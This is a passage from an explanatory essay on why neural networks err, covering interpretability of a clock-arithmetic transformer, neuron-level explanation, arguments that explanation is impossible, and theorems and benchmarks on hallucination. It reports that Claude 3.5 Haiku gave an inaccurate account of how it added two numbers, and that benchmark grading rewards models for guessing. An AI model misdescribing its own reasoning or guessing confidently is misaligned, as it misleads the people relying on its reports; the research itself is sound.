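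None of these studies traces an everyday error of a leading model to an attention glitch. Glitches are also a doubtful explanation for most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions. Most of those errors involved misreading a picture, and models from different companies tended to fail the same prompts, whereas in the flip-flop experiments, changing only the random seed could greatly change the error rate.

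## A network for clock arithmetic that researchers could explain

Opacity can't cause a neural network's errors in the way that a bad local optimum or a gap in the training data can, because a network computes the same outputs whether or not anyone understands it. But opacity can let errors persist, because people who don't know how a network works may not find its faults or know how to repair them. Bai and colleagues, for example, could repair their multiplication network only after working out what it lacked. Clock arithmetic, a simpler task, shows more exactly how much an explanation helps.

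In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again at 0 after 112. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 113. The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons (also called units). Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

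### Adding angles

The network receives the numbers only as symbols, with no size or order. During training it learned to turn each one into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so 9 + 5 is 2.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles by the school formulas:

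cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 270° and 150°, the first formula gives 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network avoids this by using several hands that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. Here is the effect on the 12-hour clock of adding a second hand that moves 150° per hour:

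| Hours away from the right answer | Score from the 30° hand | Score from the 150° hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five hands, and its score for the answer c to a + b is approximately

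α₁₄ · cos(14θ) + α₃₅ · cos(35θ) + α₄₁ · cos(41θ) + α₄₂ · cos(42θ) + α₅₂ · cos(52θ), where θ = 360° · (a + b − c) / 113

Each α is the weight of one hand, and its subscript is the number of full turns that the hand makes in 113 hours.

### Testing the explanation

There are about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores, with only the five α's to adjust.

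A formula can fit well without describing what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see what changed, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

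The finished network makes no errors. It got all the training pairs right, and its loss shows that it got all the test pairs right too. The loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network picks a wrong answer, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single error among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would therefore bring the average loss to at least about 0.00008, and the measured average was 0.00000024. This argument works because the task has so few inputs that a computer can try them all, and it doesn't need the explanation of how the network works.

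### Why the errors lasted so long

The explanation was more useful for understanding the errors the network made earlier in training. The network soon got every training pair right but most other pairs wrong, because it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

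Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network would have done with those alone. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the test results did. The network was already learning to add angles, but the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay, a training method that keeps shrinking all the weights a little, eventually removed the memorised answers, because adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks' test results never jumped. With enough training examples, the test results improved without a delay.

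So these errors came from having too few examples to rule out memorising, which the first section called estimation error. Someone who stopped training at 9,000 passes and knew only the test results might well have concluded that the network couldn't learn the task.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not show how the neurons carry out the multiplications in the school formulas. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a network that uses a qualitatively different mechanism, so each new network needs its own check. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the frequencies arise in a simpler two-layer network through a lottery-like process that depends on the random starting weights.

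### Turning an explanation into a proof

When a task has too many inputs to test them all, an explanation of how the network works might replace the exhaustive test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starts. Each had one layer with one attention head and no neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

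The head pays more attention to larger numbers, and the network copies whatever the head attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only if all four numbers are that small, as they are in about 0.01% of lists.

A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this form, never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The other is the calculation itself, run on the actual weights. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such calculations and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations it needs:

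| Method | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for impossible cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method relies on attention producing a weighted average. To show that the network is right about 12, 7, 40, 25, the method checks only simpler lists that keep the 40 and the final 25 and fill the other places with copies of a single number, such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. This leaves far fewer lists to check.

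The third method also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It handles many small numbers as a group and assumes the worst case for each group. This can be too pessimistic, because the worst case for one part of the calculation may occur when a number in the list is 3, while the worst case for another part occurs when the same number is 50. The correction in the last row of the table excludes many of these impossible combinations and doubles the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

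### What the unexplained part costs

The networks are right 99.92% of the time, but the proof that uses the whole explanation guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. Most of the difference comes from small effects that the explanation leaves out. An experimenter can ignore these effects if removing them changes nothing, but a proof has to assume that they do as much harm as possible.

That assumption can make small effects look very large. If a calculation contains 1,000 unexplained errors of 0.01 each and their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.3. But if nobody can show that the signs vary, a proof has to allow for a total of 10.

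Gross and colleagues had this problem with the table of attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying several smaller tables. One pattern in the final table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times stronger than the next. When they simplified each of the smaller tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant.

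The method can therefore also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that it can grade an explanation from any source, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Automated verifiers, by contrast, usually start from the network's general form and don't need an explanation of what it learned.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* extends the work to clock arithmetic, where the neurons were the main obstacle. It explains the neurons as approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area is close to the cosine the network needs. This explanation makes it possible to prove a bound on the whole layer's error without trying every pair of inputs.

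### How a language model adds

Language models also do arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model estimated that the sum was near 92 and, at the same time, worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

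Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. If so, a model's explanation of its own error may be just what a person would plausibly have written.

The internal evidence is better because researchers can test it by intervening. The component for 6 + 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

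To find these components, they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret. The substitute is only approximate, and it uses the model's attention patterns without explaining them. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

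### Whether individual neurons are readable

Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an image network famously responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view of neurons was largely mistaken. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

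Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

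Other researchers have found similar things with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that tracing a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in response to both a question about a password cracker, John the Ripper, and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

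Describing what individual neurons do is still far from explaining a whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also replaced neurons with simulations based on the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neurons that such a simulation could repair. The remaining 27% is much larger than the unexplained remainder that ruined some of the proofs of Gross and colleagues, and it concerns one neuron at a time.

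Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand as a whole, even if each neuron is clear.

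*Media Monitor* also quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation people understand, while Cammarata's is about whether individual parts have a job that someone can name. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a large model's behaviour current methods explain.

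### The argument that explanation is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no amount of progress will close this gap for advanced systems. For some of their decisions, any explanation will be either inaccurate or too complex for people to understand. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. A network's decision depends on all its weights, which may number in the billions.
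2. An explanation that reports them all is just a copy of the network, and one that leaves some out is inaccurate.
3. Shortening an explanation without losing anything relevant is lossless compression, and some data can't be compressed.
4. People have limited memory and intelligence, so some accurate explanations will be beyond them.
5. An ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof.

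Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems and grants that narrow ones, such as a program for tic-tac-toe, can be fully explained. The clock network is therefore not a counterexample to the conclusion. But most of the premises are about networks or explanations in general, so the clock network can be used to test them.

Yampolskiy supports the second premise with the example of a network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. He argues that an explanation naming only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision. But suppose the network approves any applicant with a total score above zero, the two main facts contribute 5 points, and each of the others can subtract at most 0.05. The others can then subtract no more than 4.9 points, so the two main facts are enough to guarantee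 approval. Naming them does not give the exact score, but it is a completely accurate explanation of why the applicant got the loan. Such a limit is difficult to prove for a real network, where the effect of one fact depends on the others.

No compression method can shorten every string of N bits, because there are 2ᴺ of them and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. It doesn't follow that a trained network can't be compressed. In the clock network, a table of 57,856 numbers converts the neurons' outputs into scores. Ten directions, two for each frequency, reproduce the table with an error of under 0.55%. This compression is inexact, but when Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the network's loss fell by half.

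Gödel's theorem does not help the argument much either. It concerns systems of proof that cover infinitely many numbers, whereas a network computes its answer to one input in a finite calculation that anyone with the weights can repeat. Yampolskiy also concedes that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning. More importantly, explaining a decision is different from proving it correct, because wrong answers also have explanations, and those are the ones that matter for repairing errors.

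The limits of human understanding are harder to dismiss. A computer can check millions of steps that nobody will read, as in the proofs of Gross and colleagues, but people still had to find the explanation behind those proofs. Nobody has found such an explanation for a whole language model, and perhaps no person could hold one in mind.

### Explaining one kind of error

People rarely need to understand a whole network to deal with a particular error, just as a mechanic can fix a car's brakes without understanding its radio. This is a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can find out why a black-box system failed or make it safer.

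Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence saying that the user planned to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature involved in refusals, which turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought the accuracy back up to 93%.

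The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and a company would not want to make this repair, because the same feature may help the model refuse requests it should refuse. The explanation also does not account for the last 7% of the questions. Still, a single feature caused most of the errors in a model that nobody fully understands.

Lindsey and colleagues explained another error in the same model. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. By default, the model activates features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names switch them off. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do this, although the model had not learned the titles of any of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

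Partial explanations can also expose faults that tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, but examining their neurons helped to show that most of the training methods had apparently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. However, readable neurons were usually worse at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

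Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards partial explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team previously aimed mainly to fully understand how networks work. Its priorities now include finding the root causes of specific unwanted behaviour, and most of its research is meant to be useful to safety work within 18 months.

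## Invented facts and the proofs that they cannot be avoided

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy is another example. Unlike the answers to the easy questions that leading models sometimes fail, a birthday cannot be worked out by reasoning.

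Several researchers have offered proofs that language models must hallucinate. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the premises, including the definition of hallucination.

### A world built to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, start from four premises:

1. A language model is a computable function. It accepts any text as input and always finishes with an output.
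2. Every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f, which stands for the world.
3. Training shows the model the correct outputs for some finite number of inputs. The model as it stands after each training example counts as a separate version.
4. A model hallucinates if every version of it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

The proof then constructs a world in which this happens. It uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that a program can list every version of every model in question. This is possible for all models whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which includes every current one. Number the versions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number the possible inputs in the same way. Here are invented outputs for four versions, with numbers as answers:

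| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Version 1 | 4 | **0** | 5 | 2 |
| Version 2 | 3 | 7 | **9** | 2 |
| Version 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 1 | 10 | 7 |

Each correct answer is the number on the diagonal, in bold, plus 1. Version 0 is wrong about input 0, version 1 about input 1, and so on, so every version makes at least one error. The function f is computable, because a program can find the answer for input 2, for example, by running version 2 on it and adding 1. The argument holds even though the models trained on f, because the numbering ensures that each version trained only on answers that the construction had already fixed.

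A small change to the proof gives every version infinitely many errors. The correct answer for input n is now chosen to differ from the outputs of all versions from 0 to n, not just version n. Version 0 is then wrong about every input, and version 100 is wrong about every input from number 100 onwards.

The theorem says that for any such list of models, there is some world in which every model on the list is wrong about nearly everything. Our world is plainly not like that. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. But only a weaker result does, which is that no single model can compute every computable function, so every model gets some questions wrong. The proof gives no error rate and no reason to think that people would ask those questions.

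The paper also lists tasks that are too long to complete. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings, so any model will fail, but a model that replied "that would take too long" would not be inventing anything. Under the definition, this reply is still an error, because f allows only one correct output. Yet Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also state that their theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as databases, search engines and calculators, and that it offers little insight into probabilities.

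The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theorem to argue for managing hallucinations rather than trying to eliminate them. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The network for clock arithmetic makes no errors on its 12,769 inputs, and a contrived function on other inputs would not change this.

### Infinitely many errors, but rare ones

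Errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. Suppose people ask one question half of the time, another a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by showing that there is a single world in which every computable model hallucinates. But they also prove that in any world, including that one, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. The method needs enough training data, all of it correct, with the same mix of questions that users will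 ask.

The method in the proof memorises every question in the training data with its answer, and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, it has already stored almost every question it is asked. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of only 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that without further assumptions about language, no method could work with much less data.

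The theorem shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why today's models hallucinate as often as they do, and Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the cause must be the data or the algorithm. In the terms of the first section, the errors can be bounded at any level above zero but not eliminated, though the theorem doesn't show how to build a better model.

The memoriser's remaining errors are empty replies, which the definition counts as hallucinations unless the world includes them among the acceptable answers. If declining to answer were never an error, the memoriser would never hallucinate, however little data it had.

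### The future and the parts of the network

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who was not involved in the 2024 paper, rejects the diagonal argument but accepts its conclusion. One of his objections is that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them and a large enough training set could in principle contain them all. Such a training set is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

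His own argument is that nothing guarantees that new questions will resemble the training data, though he agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that hallucinations can become rare if they do. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same time every day, concludes that it always will be, and is wrong on the day it is slaughtered. Further training can correct a model that contradicts a fact in its training data, but no amount of past data could have ruled out a wrong generalisation to a case outside that data. A second model trained to detect hallucinations would have the same weakness, because it must generalise too.

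This is the old problem of induction, and it applies to people as much as to machines. It shows that nobody can guarantee that a model's generalisations are correct, which is weaker than showing that some of them must fail. Bowen Xu considers having the model answer "I don't know" to everything outside the training data, but rejects this because a model given 1 + 1 = 2 and x · 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 · 2. That is a good objection to a model that never generalises, but it doesn't apply to one that answers only when it is confident, although such a model's confidence estimates would sometimes be wrong.

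Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge, who compete to shape the answer. He proves that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their bids can meet four conditions at once: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best answer the knowledge allows. Two further theorems, one about combining probabilities and one about transformers, show a similar excess of confidence under other assumptions.

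The title makes a stronger claim than the current text, revised in 2026, which describes the result as conditional and says it does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The excess confidence can also accompany a correct answer. One of Karpowicz's own examples shows how far this is from ordinary hallucination. A model has information that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It could invent an agreement, or it could report the information it has and add that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second answer as a sacrifice because users may find it less satisfying, even though it contains no falsehood.

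### Judging statements and generating them

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, take a statistical approach that does give an error rate. They published a revised version of this work in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their bound on the error rate applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training turns it into an assistant. They assume that the training text contains no errors, since errors in the text would only add to the model's own.

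Take a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest false. Let |V| be the number of valid ones and |E| the number of false ones. Now imagine a test that shows a statement and asks whether it is valid. Half of the time the statement comes from the same source as the training text, and half of the time it is a false one picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

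error rate in generating ≥ 2 · (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements that it accepts and how often the source of the training text produces those same statements.

A model used as a judge can make two kinds of error. The first is to accept a false statement, which means giving it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates the accepted one at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The second is to reject valid statements by giving each a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the model still generates rejected statements about as often as the source does. There are at most |V| valid statements among them, so these make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The other rejected statements it generates must be false.

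Birthdays make a good example. Suppose that 80% of birthday questions are about people whose birthdays the model has memorised, and 20% are about people who never appeared in its training data. For the second group it can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right dates for these people make up 20% of the valid half of the test, which gives a judging error of 10%. When the bound covers questions, it uses the numbers of valid and false answers to each one. Here there are 2 valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. With δ = 0, the model's error rate must be at least

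2 · 10% − 2/364 ≈ 19.5%

The actual rate is 20% · 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is close.

Judging can also be hard because the type of network may be unable to make the distinction. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't distinguish cases where "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" from those where it should continue with "his mind", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence. It must get at least half of such cases wrong.

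### Facts that appear once

The 20% in the example was an assumption. Nobody can count the facts missing from a real training set, but Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how often they will come up. Suppose a text gives birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two people with obituaries in a local paper once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is 20%.

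Kalai and colleagues use this to prove a bound for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Let s be the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The correction terms matter unless the data is very large. With 100 million examples, 364 false dates per person and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%, and with one million it is only 7.7%.

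The theorem uses the facts that a model saw once only to estimate how many others are missing from its training data. It does not imply that the model hallucinates about the facts it saw once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that memorises every fact in its data, including those that appear once, and guesses about the rest. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the theorem's lower bound could hardly be much higher.

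Country capitals appear so often that the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem accounts less well for invented references, because publications usually appear in many places and few should be one-offs, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such lists less well than a database does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means that counting rare facts won't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

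An earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, depended on an odd definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer papers avoid this problem by allowing a statement to be valid even if it does not occur in the training text.

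### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

These bounds depend heavily on δ, which measures how far a model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A small δ means that a language model passes a weak version of this test, at a single threshold.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale everything to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss as this factor changes. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment lowers the loss, so the model is not yet at a local minimum. Hallucinations of this kind therefore occur when training has gone well but the data lacks the facts, not because training got stuck in a bad local optimum. In the terms of the first section, they are mostly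 estimation error.

Now suppose the birthday model outputs "I don't know" for everyone who is not in its training data, so its error rate is zero. The bound still holds, because the model is no longer calibrated. All of its answers now have a high probability, but those answers make up only 80% of what the source of the training text produces. The other 20% are the birthdays of people who are not in the training data. So δ is 20%, and the bound falls below zero.

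Kalai and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The system would be of little use as an assistant, but it refutes the claim that every language model must invent facts. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough, because a calibrated model would give that answer only as often as the phrase appears in that text, and not necessarily about the people whose details it doesn't know.

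Later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default when a question contains no familiar name. The bounds therefore don't rule out an assistant that abstains when it should. It is harder to explain why current assistants still guess.

### Grading that rewards guessing

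Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks used to test models, most of which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the work, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a guess might be right but a blank always scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

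Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which a model ought to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability q can then expect

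q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

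The first row shows ordinary grading, where guessing 365 unknown birthdays gains one point on average. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guesses lose 363 points on average.

Penalties of this kind are old, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the rule, which they call an open rubric. No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the rule is hidden, a model has no way to adjust how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers pay little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

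### What abstaining costs

For the Nature paper, the researchers tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these shares of right, wrong and missing answers, before and after adding the check:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
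|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For every ten wrong answers the check removed, it also removed two to five right ones. With the check, GPT-5 would have left 44% of these questions unanswered instead of 7%. Many errors remained, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher with the check.

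The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule is evidently not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one useful technique. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from such scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different scoring rules. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model still has to estimate how much an error would matter.

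### Rates in autumn 2026

The company Artificial Analysis regularly tests how models handle facts they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, without search or other tools.

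The test's hallucination rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

So it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. A second figure, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score is the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

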